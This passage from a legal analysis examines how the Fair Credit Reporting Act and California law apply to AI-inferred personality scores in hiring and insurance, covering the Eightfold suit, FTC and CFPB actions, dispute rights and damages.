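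The advertising and the denials could both be true. Eightfold might train its model on a billion profiles, stripped of names, and still add nothing from outside to any particular applicant's file. In the notation above, the billion profiles would be in $\theta$ and not in $o$. The plaintiffs, however, read the privacy policy as letting Eightfold keep an applicant's data and use it later, both for that person's applications to other employers and for judging other people. Eightfold looks much more like an agency with files if it stores one employer's applicant data where it can serve another employer, and more like a company that rents out software if it keeps each customer's data apart. Only evidence from inside the company can settle which it does.

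A judge decides a motion to dismiss before seeing any such evidence. The judge must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations and ask only whether they make a plausible case, so Eightfold's denials alone cannot win the motion. Fannie Mae lost at this stage in 2017, in an earlier suit over Desktop Underwriter. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Dismissal of Plaintiffs FCRA Complaint Against Fannie Mae* (2017) reports that the borrowers had alleged enough to suggest Fannie Mae might be a reporting agency. That decision was unpublished, so it does not bind other courts. Fannie Mae won two years later, once a court had a full record.

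But repeating the statute is not enough. Juster alleged that HireRight had interviewed his neighbors, friends or associates, and Chen disregarded this because Juster had copied the Act's wording and named nobody. Kistler and Bhaumik do better by quoting Eightfold's own pages about the score. Chen's order also shows the risk in quoting, because a judge may read all of a document that a complaint relies on, including the parts that help the other side. The theory that Eightfold evaluates applicants seems strong enough to survive the motion, while the theory that it keeps secret dossiers on them depends more on what the plaintiffs can find out later.

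The July reply completed the briefing. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the question as open on October 1, and no ruling appears to have been reported since.

### An employer's own model

Suppose the freight company buys no profiles and instead hires two data scientists, who train a model on the records of its current staff and use it to score applicants' résumés and public posts. The company now assembles and evaluates information on thousands of people, but it isn't a reporting agency, and its scores aren't consumer reports, because it supplies the results to nobody else. Dana therefore has no right under the Act to learn that the score exists, even if it is less accurate than the vendor's.

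If the company scrapes the posts itself, it hasn't bought a report from anyone, but the Act can still apply if it buys data. If it feeds a purchased background check into its model, the firm that sold the check is an agency, and the company owes Dana the usual notices about that check. Bloomberg Government points out that the duties can apply whether a recruiter, a fixed rule or a machine learning model acts on the report.

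The freight company would come closer to being an agency if it regularly passed its scores to others, even without selling them. The definition includes a "cooperative nonprofit basis", so ten freight companies that pooled their scores on drivers and coordinators could create a reporting agency without making a profit.

If the freight company downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer resembles the software seller in the 1997 letter. Rented models are harder to classify. If a vendor builds a model only from the freight company's records but runs it on the vendor's servers, the vendor still holds the data and performs the calculation. This is roughly how Eightfold portrays its own business, and the courts have not said whether such an arrangement makes the vendor a reporting agency.

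### A recruiter with a chatbot

A recruiter could also type Dana's name into a general chatbot and ask whether she would be a reliable coordinator. The chatbot searches the web, finds her LinkedIn page and her jokes about group projects, and writes a paragraph much like the vendor's profile. The recruiter works for the freight company and doesn't share the answer outside it, so the freight company is not a reporting agency.

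The chatbot's developer charges for subscriptions, and its system has gathered and evaluated information about Dana in any ordinary sense of those words. What is probably missing is the purpose. The developer sells a product for writing code, planning trips and a great many other things. It may know perfectly well that some customers use it to vet applicants, but in *Zabriskie* the borrowers failed with a similar argument, that lenders would inevitably use DU Findings to judge them. On that reasoning, nobody in this exchange is a reporting agency. (If the recruiter uses a free version, the developer can also dispute whether it works for "monetary fees".)

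The developer would count as a reporting agency if it advertised the chatbot for checking candidates or sold a special version for hiring. A line in the terms of service forbidding this use would then offer little protection, as the FTC's case against Spokeo suggests. Thomson Reuters had a better defense because it took measures to enforce its ban on employment checks. A small company that offers the same chatbot on a page called "candidate check" for $20 a name would probably be an agency, even if it built none of the underlying model, because its purpose is plain.

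Many recruiters work for outside firms that find candidates for several employers. If such a firm routinely asks a chatbot to assess people's characters and passes the answers to its clients for a fee, it is evaluating information on consumers in order to supply it to third parties. The firm could then itself be the reporting agency, probably without realizing it. The Act's exclusion for recruitment agencies would probably not apply if the assessments involved no interviews.

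### People who never applied

Sourcing tools search for people who might suit a job, most of whom have not applied for it. For example, a rival freight company might pay for a list of 500 coordinators, ranked by a model's predictions of their reliability, and not call Dana, who is ranked 412th.

The maker of this list fits most of the agency definition better than Eightfold does. It gathers its data from outside sources, charges employers for the results, and cannot argue that the people listed sent in résumés for this purpose. It is less clear that the maker meets the last element, which requires an intent to supply *consumer reports*, because a consumer report must bear on someone's eligibility. The maker can argue that Dana's eligibility was never in question, since she had not applied for a job. The closest precedent, *Sweet v. LinkedIn*, gives this argument some support because the judge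 distinguished a tool for finding people from one for judging them.

The statute's wording favors Dana, because its definition of employment purposes does not mention an application and includes retention, for which current employees rarely apply. The result may therefore depend on the kind of list. A list of everyone in Ohio with a forklift certificate is close to a directory, but a ranking by predicted reliability already includes a judgment about each person. An employer who starts at the top uses that judgment to choose among them.

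A court might hesitate to apply the Act because doing so would make ranking strangers by character nearly unworkable as a business. An employer cannot easily get the required written permission from 500 people who have never heard of it. A judge might infer that Congress never meant the Act to cover such rankings, or might conclude that the permission rule is meant to prevent people from being ranked without their consent.

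### Ways to close the gap

The plaintiffs in *Kistler* want the courts to apply the existing definition of a reporting agency to companies that host and run the scoring. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues against stretching the Act to AI developers and would leave the matter to legislators. That argument is reasonable for general-purpose developers and makers of simple databases, but less persuasive for a company that sells a score for each applicant, since the statute has always included the word "evaluating".

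Even if the plaintiffs won, the Act would still not cover the freight company's own model, and the ruling could make such models more attractive. A large employer that found the Act's duties burdensome could build its own scoring system, while smaller employers kept buying regulated reports. To prevent this, Congress would have to remove the third-party requirement, at least for automated evaluations. It would also have to set some threshold for coverage, because otherwise a manager who uses a spreadsheet to average six applicants' marks would have the same duties to them as a credit bureau.

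Pauline Kim and Erika Hanson examined software for personnel decisions in *People Analytics and the Regulation of Information Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2016) and concluded that the Act's procedures can help a worker challenge inaccurate information, but do little to limit invasive data collection or prevent discrimination. A wider definition would extend those procedures to more companies, so the freight company might have to show Dana its score and hear her objections, but it could keep reading her posts.

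## What the law requires once a profile is covered

Suppose a court has decided that Dana's profile is a consumer report and that its vendor is a consumer reporting agency. The freight company and the vendor then have duties at every stage of the hire. Congress designed most of these duties for reports about debts, convictions and past jobs.

### Notice and consent

Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* (§ 1681b), the vendor may not send the profile until the freight company certifies that it has told Dana about the profile and has her permission, that it will show her the profile before acting on it, and that it will not use the profile to break equal opportunity law.

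The company must give Dana a clear and conspicuous notice in a document that may also include a place for her to authorize the report, but nothing else. The company only has to disclose that it may obtain a consumer report for employment purposes. It doesn't have to mention personality, her posts or the vendor's name, so Dana could easily sign the document thinking that the company wants to check for a criminal record.

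An applicant can refuse, but nothing in § 1681b(b) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act stops an employer from dropping applicants who do. Someone who needs the job will sign, so the consent requirement gives her little choice. The notice is probably more useful, because it at least warns her to check what her accounts show the public. The Act is stricter about medical information, which an agency may supply to an employer only if it is relevant to the employment decision and the applicant has agreed in writing to a specific use. Congress set no such relevance test for information about character.

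Some of the freight company's drivers would get less protection than Dana. A special rule covers jobs for which the Secretary of Transportation can set qualifications and working hours, if the applicant has dealt with the employer only by mail, phone or computer. A driver who applies online can consent orally or with a click. The company can reject the driver before giving notice, send the notice within three business days, and supply the profile only if the driver asks.

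### A copy before the rejection

If the recruiter intends to reject Dana even partly because of the profile, the company must first give her a copy of it and a written description of her rights. The statute does not specify how long the company must then wait. Fisher Phillips describes the wait as "a reasonable period of time".

For an inferred trait, this copy may be the most useful thing the Act provides. Dana sees the words "low conscientiousness, not a team player" while the company can still change its decision, and she can explain that she works nights and that her LinkedIn page leaves out her current job. The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* (§ 1681e) also forbids the contract clause that Retail Credit used in the 1960s. An agency cannot stop a customer who has acted against someone from showing that person the report.

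Employers could easily overlook this duty when software ranks applicants. A recruiter who sorts 400 applicants by score and reads only the top 50 applications may not think of the other 350 people as rejected because of a report. But their scores are at least part of the reason nobody read their applications, so the company probably owes each of them a copy of their report.

If the company still rejects Dana, § 1681m of the U.S. Code requires it to send her a final notice with the agency's name, address and telephone number. If a decision is based on a credit score, the notice must also give the score and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. Someone refused a car loan can therefore learn that late payments hurt their score. Dana gets no such reasons for her conscientiousness score, because the Act defines a credit score as a lender's tool for predicting credit behavior.

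### Her file and the model

Dana can ask the vendor for all the information in her file. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* (§ 1681g) also entitles her to the sources of that information and to the name of every employer that obtained a report on her in the past two years. If the sources include a stranger's account, she will know what went wrong.

The vendor may not have to give Dana the score itself, because section 1681g does not require an agency to disclose "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors relating to the consumer". The vendor will argue that a conscientiousness score is a predictor. Dana can reply that the same section gives "risk score" and "risk predictor" as alternative names for a credit score, which suggests that the exemption concerns lending. The words "any other" favor the vendor, though, and no court seems to have ruled on personality scores. If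 the vendor is right, it can refuse to give Dana her score, but she can still get it from the freight company.

Dana's file might also be nearly empty. Ramirez (2025) notes in *Reyes v. Equifax Information Services, L.L.C.* that a file consists of what an agency has "recorded and retained". A vendor that reads her posts, computes a score and deletes the posts has little left to show her.

Dana has no right to see the model. Its weights are the same for everyone, so they are hard to describe as information about her, and even the rules for credit scores require disclosure of only the main factors, not the formula. She could therefore see every post the software read without learning that the time of day counted against her.

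### Disputing a judgment

If Dana disputes something in her file, § 1681i requires the vendor to reinvestigate and to consider any relevant information she sends. Within 30 days it must correct or delete anything that is "inaccurate or incomplete or cannot be verified". If that doesn't resolve the dispute, she can add a short statement, and the vendor must include it or a summary in later reports. The Act doesn't require the freight company to hold the job open while the vendor reinvestigates.

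This works for the facts behind the profile. Dana can prove with pay slips that she has had her current job for three years. But adding that job may not change the label, as the earlier example showed.

It is much harder to say what would prove "low conscientiousness" false. Dana could take a questionnaire and score well, but the vendor could reply that applicants flatter themselves. Her manager could vouch for her, but that is only another opinion. The vendor could rerun the software and get the same answer, but that would show only that the software is consistent. Dana might seem not to need proof, since the vendor must delete whatever it cannot verify, and nobody can verify a trait the way they can verify a date of employment.

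Courts have mostly rejected that argument in cases about debts. Mary Reyes said that more than $2,500 of charges on her credit card were fraudulent, but her bank said they were valid. She argued that Equifax had to delete the debt because it could not verify who was right. The federal appeals court for Texas and neighboring states disagreed. Judge Ramirez wrote for the court that an alleged error must first be "sufficiently objectively verifiable", and that an unresolved legal dispute over a debt is not.

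A second appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, applied much the same test in July 2026 in *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc.* (FindLaw). Robbin Ward's daughter had rented an apartment in his name, and her unpaid rent ended up on his credit report. A jury awarded him $500,000 for emotional distress against the debt collector that reported it, but the appeals court took the award away. It held that an error counts only if it is "objectively and readily verifiable", and the collector could not have known whether Ward was involved in the scheme without judging his honesty.

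Neither case involved a personality trait, and extending them to one would perversely make an agency safer from disputes the vaguer its accusations were. Whether Ward knew about the lease is at least a question of fact. If his claim was too hard to verify, Dana's looks hopeless.

Dana has some good arguments against that extension. Courts excused agencies from deciding disputes over debts partly because the lender is better placed to investigate, and the borrower can take the argument there. Dana's vendor came up with the claim that she was careless itself, so there is no lender or employer better placed to investigate it. *Pinner v. Schmidt* (1986), which Ramirez discusses, also helps her. The court found it unreasonable for an agency to check a disputed debt only with a manager at the man's former employer when it knew the two had a personal feud. Checking Dana's profile by running the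 same model on the same posts is a similar mistake.

Her best argument may be that the profile is misleading. Under *Ward*, a report can be inaccurate if it leaves out enough to give a materially false impression. According to that opinion, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also treats materially misleading information as inaccurate. A "low" label on its own doesn't show how often people who receive it are actually above average. Vendors could answer this objection by printing the uncertainty next to the label, which would be an improvement even if some recruiters ignored it.

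### What "maximum possible accuracy" means

Section 1681e(b) requires an agency to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The FTC (1980) explained that Congress knew some mistakes were inevitable and chose not to hold agencies liable for every one.

The duty applies to judgments of character. James Millstone, an editor at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, bought car insurance in 1971 after moving from Washington. O'Hanlon Reports told the insurer that his former neighbors thought him a "hippie" type, suspected him of using drugs and criticized his "utter lack of reasoning and judgment". *Millstone v. O'Hanlon Reports, Inc* (Wangelin, 1974) found that the investigator had spent less than half an hour on the report and had taken everything from one neighbor while claiming to have polled four. O'Hanlon's manual called for a second source for anything adverse. It also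 instructed staff to keep a person's file out of sight in a desk drawer and to read a summary aloud too quickly for anyone to copy it down.

Millstone won, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in *Millstone v. O'Hanlon Reports, Inc.* (Clark, 1976). Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice, also rejected O'Hanlon's claim that the First Amendment protected its reports, because he considered them commercial speech. The Supreme Court has since given commercial speech more protection, so a vendor of AI profiles might try the argument again.

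The courts did not have to decide whether Millstone lacked judgment, because O'Hanlon's procedures were so bad. A recheck could correct the rumors about him, but it couldn't settle what type of person he was. Clark wrote that the recheck had found every allegation untrue. But according to Wangelin's trial findings, the recheck still found that neighbors considered Millstone a "hippy type", now because he had let peace demonstrators stay in his house.

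Under *Millstone*, a vendor would struggle to show that its procedures are reasonable if it matches people by name alone or has never checked its scores against anything else. A court could also hold a vendor to its own published methods, as Wangelin held O'Hanlon to its manual. But a person suing under § 1681e(b) generally has to show that the report was inaccurate as well as carelessly made, so Dana would again have to prove that she is conscientious.

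The Act does not require a score to predict job performance, so a report can be perfectly accurate and still be useless. For example, these duties would not prevent an agency from selling employers their applicants' star signs, as long as the birthdays were correct and everyone completed the paperwork.

### A right to reasonable inferences

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposes a remedy for this gap. The paper is about European data protection law, but its idea fits Dana's case well. It covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate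 and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

The law would require the vendor to explain why late-night posts are a sign of carelessness in someone who works nights, and to publish evidence that its scores are valid. Dana would no longer have to prove anything about her character.

One objection is that statistical reliability describes groups. A model that does well on 10,000 people can still be wrong about Dana, and a good justification for it would make her mistaken score harder to challenge. The word "acceptable" is also vague, so a regulator would have to decide which inferences about workers qualify. Large vendors would handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Vendors would complain about exposing trade secrets, although a confidential audit could address much of that concern. Employers could add that a recruiter may reject Dana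 on a hunch without justifying it to anyone, so a strict rule for software might lead them to rely on hunches again.

The last objection is the most serious, because people have a poor record of judging social media pages too. But it is mainly an argument against a ban. Requiring vendors to test whether their scores predict anything about the job would be a modest demand, and would avoid most of the dispute over what is acceptable.

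### Damages

A person can recover only actual losses for a negligent violation. Dana would have to show what she lost because of the violation, which is difficult if the company might have rejected her anyway. If the violation was willful, she can instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, as FindLaw's *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc* explains. She may also receive punitive damages. Under *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), willful violations include reckless ones but not those based on a reasonable misreading of the Act. Vendors can argue that any misreading was reasonable because the law on AI profiles is unsettled.

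Punitive damages can far exceed the amount originally at stake. Millstone, whose insurance policy cost $68, received $2,500 for his worry and lost sleep, $25,000 in punitive damages and $12,500 for legal fees.

Class actions can multiply the statutory damages. Suppose a vendor willfully sold profiles of 20,000 applicants without getting the required certifications. The class would recover $2 million at $100 per applicant, or $20 million at $1,000 per applicant, before any punitive damages.

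In federal court, the class could be much smaller. The Constitution lets people sue there only if they have a concrete injury, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court held that breaking the FCRA does not always cause one. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could recover for the false alerts. The Court compared their injury to defamation, which requires the statement to have reached someone other than its subject.

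If only 5,000 of the 20,000 profiles had reached an employer, the federal class would shrink to at most 5,000 people, with claims worth $500,000 to $5 million. The freight company did receive Dana's profile, so she is in a stronger position than someone whose score stayed in a database. An applicant whose profile was fair but whose consent form was defective might have no federal case.

### The split in California

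State courts do not have to follow the federal rule that a plaintiff must show concrete harm, even when they apply a federal statute. Fliegel and Simons observe in *California Courts of Appeal Split on State Law Standing Requirement* that more FCRA claims have been filed or have remained in state court since 2016, when the Supreme Court began to insist on that rule.

California's appeal courts disagree about whether to impose a similar requirement. In *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), a man sued over a background check form, and the Fifth District held that an "informational injury that causes no adverse effect" was not enough to sue, according to SHRM's *California Court Issues Favorable Background Check Ruling*. The state's supreme court declined to review the case. *Muha v. Experian* (2024) followed *Limon* in a case about a missing notice of rights, according to Public Justice, a legal advocacy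 group.

On June 4, 2026, the First District refused to follow *Limon* in *Askins*. Terry Askins had applied to CRST, a trucking company, and said that its long and confusing forms had left him unaware that it would check his background. The court held that he needed no injury beyond the violation of his rights. The Act provides for "actual damages" *or* damages of $100 to $1,000, and the second would be pointless if it required the same proof as the first. Congress had also titled the 1996 amendment "Minimum Civil Liability for Willful Noncompliance". *Limon* had relied on a 2019 dictionary to conclude that "damages" means compensation for a loss, but the court found a broader definition in the 1990 edition, which was in use when Congress chose the word.

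*Askins* seems the better reading of the statute, and its interpretation of the damages clause matches that of several federal appeals courts. Until the California Supreme Court settles the matter, whether a plaintiff has a case may depend on where they sue. The suit against Eightfold began in Contra Costa County, which is in the First District. If the federal court found that some claims lacked a concrete injury, it would normally return them to state court there, so a defendant that won this point might still have to defend against those claims.

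California also has a stricter law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975. It covers reports on character whether or not the agency gathered the information through interviews. In their notice, employers must identify the agency and warn applicants that the report may cover their character, so a Californian in Dana's position would have a better idea of what she was signing.

Under the California act, a person can recover actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, according to AALRR's *California Court Allows Case to Move Forward Due to Background Check Form*. The $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions. If 50 people sued individually and won, they would receive at least $500,000 in total, compared with at most $50,000 in statutory damages under the federal Act for one willful violation each.

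Two appeals court decisions in 2026 made these claims easier to bring. Duane Morris' *No Actual Harm Required* (2026) describes *Yeh v. Barrington*, in which the court let tenants sue a landlord over its screening even though they had got their apartments and did not allege any errors in their reports. *Parsonage v. Wal-Mart* reached the same result for a job applicant. Mondaq's *New Court of Appeal Rulings Find Actual Damages Not Required* quotes the *Parsonage* court saying that the legislature wanted "more stringent consumer protections than the FCRA". Public Justice reports that the state supreme court declined to review the decision.

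A Californian with Dana's profile would therefore find it much easier to win a case over a missing or defective form than over a wrong score, because she could be awarded $10,000 without proving that she is conscientious.

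## What federal regulators have done

Dana might not have to sue, because the FTC and the CFPB can both act against a company that sells personality profiles without following the FCRA. But no federal agency appears to have won a contested ruling that an AI-inferred personality profile is a consumer report. The FTC's closest matters ended in a closing letter and two settlements, and they mainly concerned posts, personal details and criminal records rather than character scores. The CFPB addressed scores in guidance issued in October 2024 but withdrew it less than seven months later.

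### Social Intelligence

Social Intelligence sold employers reports on what job applicants had posted on social networks. FTC staff investigated whether the company was complying with the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and closed the matter on May 9, 2011. Maneesha Mithal (2011), an associate director at the FTC, wrote to the company's lawyer that it was a consumer reporting agency because it "assembles or evaluates" information that employers use to decide who is eligible for a job. She added that the Act's duties, including taking reasonable steps toward maximum possible accuracy, "apply equally in the social networking context".

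The company does not seem to have resisted that description. In MediaPost's *FTC: Data Mining Company Subject To Consumer Protection Laws*, company representative Andrews said that the Act "doesn't really contemplate the Internet, much less social media", but also that the company had hired two law firms to work out how to comply. The company already required employers to notify applicants they rejected and offer them a way to dispute the report.

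Mithal's reasoning extends easily to Dana's vendor, which also collects posts and goes further by scoring them. But the letter is a weak precedent because it gives the view of FTC staff about a company that was willing to comply, and Mithal made no finding on whether the company had broken the law.

### Spokeo and the recruiters' tab

Spokeo, unlike Social Intelligence, denied being a reporting agency. It merged data from hundreds of sources, including social networks, into profiles of named people. A profile could show someone's address, age range, hobbies, ethnicity and religion, along with graphics of their "economic health".

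The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction and Other Relief* (2012), filed for the FTC, gives the government's account of how Spokeo sold these profiles. From 2008 the company courted recruiters by buying thousands of advertising keywords, including terms about screening applicants, and putting a "recruiters" tab at the top of its home page. In 2010 it changed its terms of service to say that it was not a reporting agency and that nobody could use its data for purposes the FCRA covers, but it did not cut off the recruiters who had already signed up or make sure that they obeyed the new terms.

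The government argued that the profiles were consumer reports because they described people's character, reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living, and because Spokeo supplied them for use in hiring. It alleged that the company had not checked who its customers were or why they wanted the data, had not taken reasonable steps to make the profiles accurate, and had not told employers about their duties under the Act.

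Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000 and to obey the Fair Credit Reporting Act in future. The FTC described the case as its first on the sale of internet and social media data for employment screening. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulation for Entry of Consent Decree and Order for Civil Penalties* (2012) settled the case "without trial or adjudication of any issue of law or fact", and Spokeo admitted none of the alleged violations. Some of the record-keeping duties in the decree apply only "if operating as a consumer reporting agency", so Spokeo could leave the screening business instead of becoming a regulated agency.

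The part of the case about existing customers may matter most to vendors of personality profiles today. A vendor that stops advertising to recruiters and rewrites its terms still has to deal with recruiters who kept their logins. The case gives less guidance on whether an inference is a consumer report. A graphic of someone's economic health is probably an inference, but the government did not discuss it separately from the addresses and hobbies.

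### Criminal records for 99 cents

Filiquarian Publishing sold 99-cent phone apps, each offering unlimited searches of criminal records in one state or county. The FTC quoted one app's advertising, which offered a quick way to check whether a prospective employee had a criminal record. Filiquarian and its records supplier, Choice Level, stated in their terms that the reports were not for employment screening and did not comply with the FCRA.

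The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2013) states that these disclaimers "contradicted and failed to counteract" the advertising. The companies settled without admitting a violation. The order carried no fine, but the FTC warned that each later breach could cost up to $16,000. In *Background screening reports and the FCRA* (2013), FTC staff told other businesses that a company that meets the definition of a reporting agency counts as one, whatever it calls itself.

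The case has some bearing on the argument that a vendor only supplies a tool. The buyer of a Filiquarian app typed in the name and ran the search, yet the FTC still treated the companies as reporting agencies. It also took action against Choice Level, which provided the data behind another company's product. That might worry a company whose personality predictions reach recruiters through other firms' software. But Joshua Linsk owned both companies, so the FTC did not have to decide how far an independent supplier is responsible.

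FTC staff posed as customers and contacted data brokers. After one of these tests, the FTC warned a broker by letter that it might be selling information for employment purposes. The FTC explained that a company that supplies employers with information to screen workers is a reporting agency, even if it gets that information from public records.

### The complaint against HireVue

Unlike these companies, HireVue claimed to measure personality. In 2019 it told employers that its video and game assessments revealed candidates' "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". According to *In re HireVue*, a summary by the privacy advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score.

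On November 6, 2019, EPIC asked the FTC to investigate HireVue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) called HireVue deceptive for denying that it used facial recognition. HireVue seems to have meant that it did not identify people by their faces, while EPIC relied on a broader FTC definition that includes reading emotions from facial geometry. EPIC also called the assessments unfair because candidates could neither avoid nor challenge secret scores, which HireVue had not shown to be accurate, reliable or valid.

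Section 5 can be used against the sale of scores that predict nothing, which the FCRA mostly does not address. Under Section 5, a company deceives its customers if it makes claims without a reasonable basis, whether or not it is a reporting agency. A vendor that advertises 80% accuracy could therefore have to show what the figure means and how it was tested. EPIC's deception charge against HireVue might have been stronger if it had been based on the company's claims about traits instead of the meaning of "facial recognition". But private individuals cannot sue under Section 5. They can only ask the FTC to act, as the American Civil Liberties Union has also done over hiring tests.

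The FTC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint, but HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. EPIC (2021) pointed out that this came a year after EPIC filed its complaint. HireVue gave a different explanation in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, saying it had stopped in March 2020 because its language analysis had improved so much that visual data no longer added much. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, also said that facial analysis "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people". Public pressure probably made the decision easier, though no regulator ordered it.

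### Training data and the CFPB's circular

The CFPB directly addressed scores in Circular 2024-06, its guidance on background dossiers and algorithmic scores, which it released on October 24, 2024. Much of the circular is about monitoring current employees with software that takes screenshots, measures keystrokes, and predicts who will quit or help organize a union. Its legal analysis also covers hiring.

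The CFPB told enforcers to ask whether an employer was using a report for employment purposes, and whether the report's maker had "assembled" or "evaluated" information on consumers to produce it. A software company could meet the second condition if its program assembled or evaluated information about the worker, or if the company had already collected other people's data to train the program.

Suppose the freight company sends a vendor only Dana's résumé, and the vendor scores it with a model trained on the careers of 50,000 other people. Under the CFPB's interpretation, the vendor could be a consumer reporting agency even though it collected nothing about Dana, because it collected the other people's career data to sell scores to employers.

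The Act's wording allows this reading. It defines an agency as one that assembles or evaluates "information on consumers" to supply consumer reports, and it does not require the information and the reports to be about the same people. But the Act's duties fit training data badly. Someone whose career is in the training set could ask to see the entry and correct it, but correcting one career in 50,000 would hardly change anybody's score. The reading could also encourage vendors to train a separate model on each employer's own records, which might leave small employers with less accurate scores. Eightfold, the defendant in *Kistler*, denies that the Act covers hiring software like its own.

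The CFPB also tried to limit the defense that a vendor only sells software. FTC staff had accepted that defense in a 1997 letter, but the CFPB considered the letter out of date for many modern products because developers now often maintain their software and license it as a continuing service. It distinguished *Zabriskie*, reasoning that Fannie Mae was only deciding which loans to buy. Both points are persuasive, but the CFPB acknowledged that its circulars do not "impose any legal requirements on external parties".

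### Two withdrawals in one week

The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, in a notice that covered 67 guidance documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Acting director Russell Vought gave three reasons, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*: the agency would issue guidance only when necessary, it was reducing enforcement in line with President Trump's directives, and it saw no reason to keep these documents.

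Vought also objected to the way agencies use guidance, citing in the notice (CFPB, 2025) a memorandum he had issued that April against its improper use. The underlying principle is that agencies should not create new obligations through guidance, according to *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025). The circular expressly created none, although a vendor that read it might well have felt pressure to comply.

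None of these reasons shows that the circular's interpretation of the FCRA was wrong. The National Consumer Law Center, which publishes legal manuals for consumer lawyers, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB did not question the analysis in any of the documents it withdrew. Vought also said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

The CFPB was more critical of its own proposed rule on data brokers, which it had published on December 13, 2024. Unlike the circular, a final rule would have bound companies. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in a notice published on May 15, 2025 (*Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)*, 2025). EPIC (2025) condemned the withdrawal and said the rule would have made clear that many data brokers are consumer reporting agencies.

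This time the agency did object to the legal reasoning, saying the proposal was in many respects "not aligned with the Bureau's current interpretation of the FCRA" (quoted in NASCUS's *CFPB withdrawal of the proposed rule on Harmful Data Broker Practices*). It also noted that commenters doubted whether the Act's text allowed such a rule. One of those commenters, the industry association CDIA, welcomed the withdrawal (CDIA, 2025).

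Dana loses little from the withdrawal of the data-broker proposal, because her vendor already fits the definition of a reporting agency. The proposal might have mattered more for the companies that supply profile makers with browsing or location data. Vendors can still cite its withdrawal as a sign that the CFPB now prefers a narrower reading of the Act, but the withdrawal of the circular isn't fair evidence of that.

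### What the withdrawals change

The most immediate effect is that a vendor selling personality scores without following the FCRA has less reason to expect a CFPB enforcement case than it did in late 2024. In *CFPB Withdraws Proposed Data Broker Rule*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz considers further federal steps on data brokers unlikely under the current administration.

The circular would have had limited weight in court even if the CFPB had kept it. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, although a well-reasoned agency view can still persuade them. Vendors can still cite the exemption for software sellers in the FTC's 2011 staff guide, and no current CFPB guidance describes that exemption as out of date.

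The withdrawal may also affect damages. In *Safeco*, the Supreme Court held that a company had not recklessly violated the FCRA, partly because no appeals court or authoritative FTC guidance had warned it against its reading of the Act. Applicants could have argued that the circular gave vendors such a warning. Now that it has been withdrawn, a vendor can more easily argue that its mistake was reasonable and so avoid damages for a willful violation.

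The Fair Credit Reporting Act itself has not changed, and applicants, state officials and the FTC can all still bring cases under it. The FTC has since acted against General Motors over driving data, which is more relevant to insurance than to hiring. The first ruling on the CFPB's reading of "assembling or evaluating" as applied to hiring scores may come in *Kistler*, which two job applicants brought without the involvement of the FTC or the CFPB.

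## Insurance underwriting

If Dana applies for car insurance, the insurer could buy the same profile that the freight company bought. The FCRA covers the profile as long as the policy is for personal use, but it protects her less than it did when she applied for the job, because the insurer does not have to ask her permission or show her the profile before acting on it. Under state insurance law, unlike under the FCRA, it also matters whether people with her score actually cost more to insure.

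### No consent, and notice only afterwards

A consumer reporting agency may supply a report for insurance underwriting without the applicant's permission. Judge Jeremy Daniel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained this in *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation*, citing a 2004 appeals court decision. The main exception is medical information, which an agency may give an insurer only with the applicant's consent.

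An agency can give insurers the names of people who have not applied for coverage, if the insurer will make each of them a firm offer. People are included on these lists unless they opt out. Employers have no similar exception, so an employer that wanted a ranked list of people who had not applied for a job would need each person's permission.

An agency must normally leave out adverse items more than seven years old, except criminal convictions. That limit does not apply to reports for life insurance of $150,000 or more, or for jobs paying at least $75,000. An insurer underwriting a policy that large could therefore buy a profile of a 40-year-old based partly on what she posted at 19.

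An employer has to show an applicant the report before acting on it, but an insurer only has to send an adverse action notice afterward. The difference is partly justified, because an insurer can refund an excessive premium and a driver can look for a cheaper policy, while a job usually goes to someone else. But the driver has to notice the problem first, and an extra $10 a month is hard to notice.

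### When a first premium is "adverse"

The Fair Credit Reporting Act counts an "increase" in the price of insurance as an adverse action. This wording is hard to apply to a person's first policy, which has no earlier price for comparison. The Supreme Court addressed the problem in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007). The case concerned credit reports, but the ruling applies equally to personality profiles that count as consumer reports.

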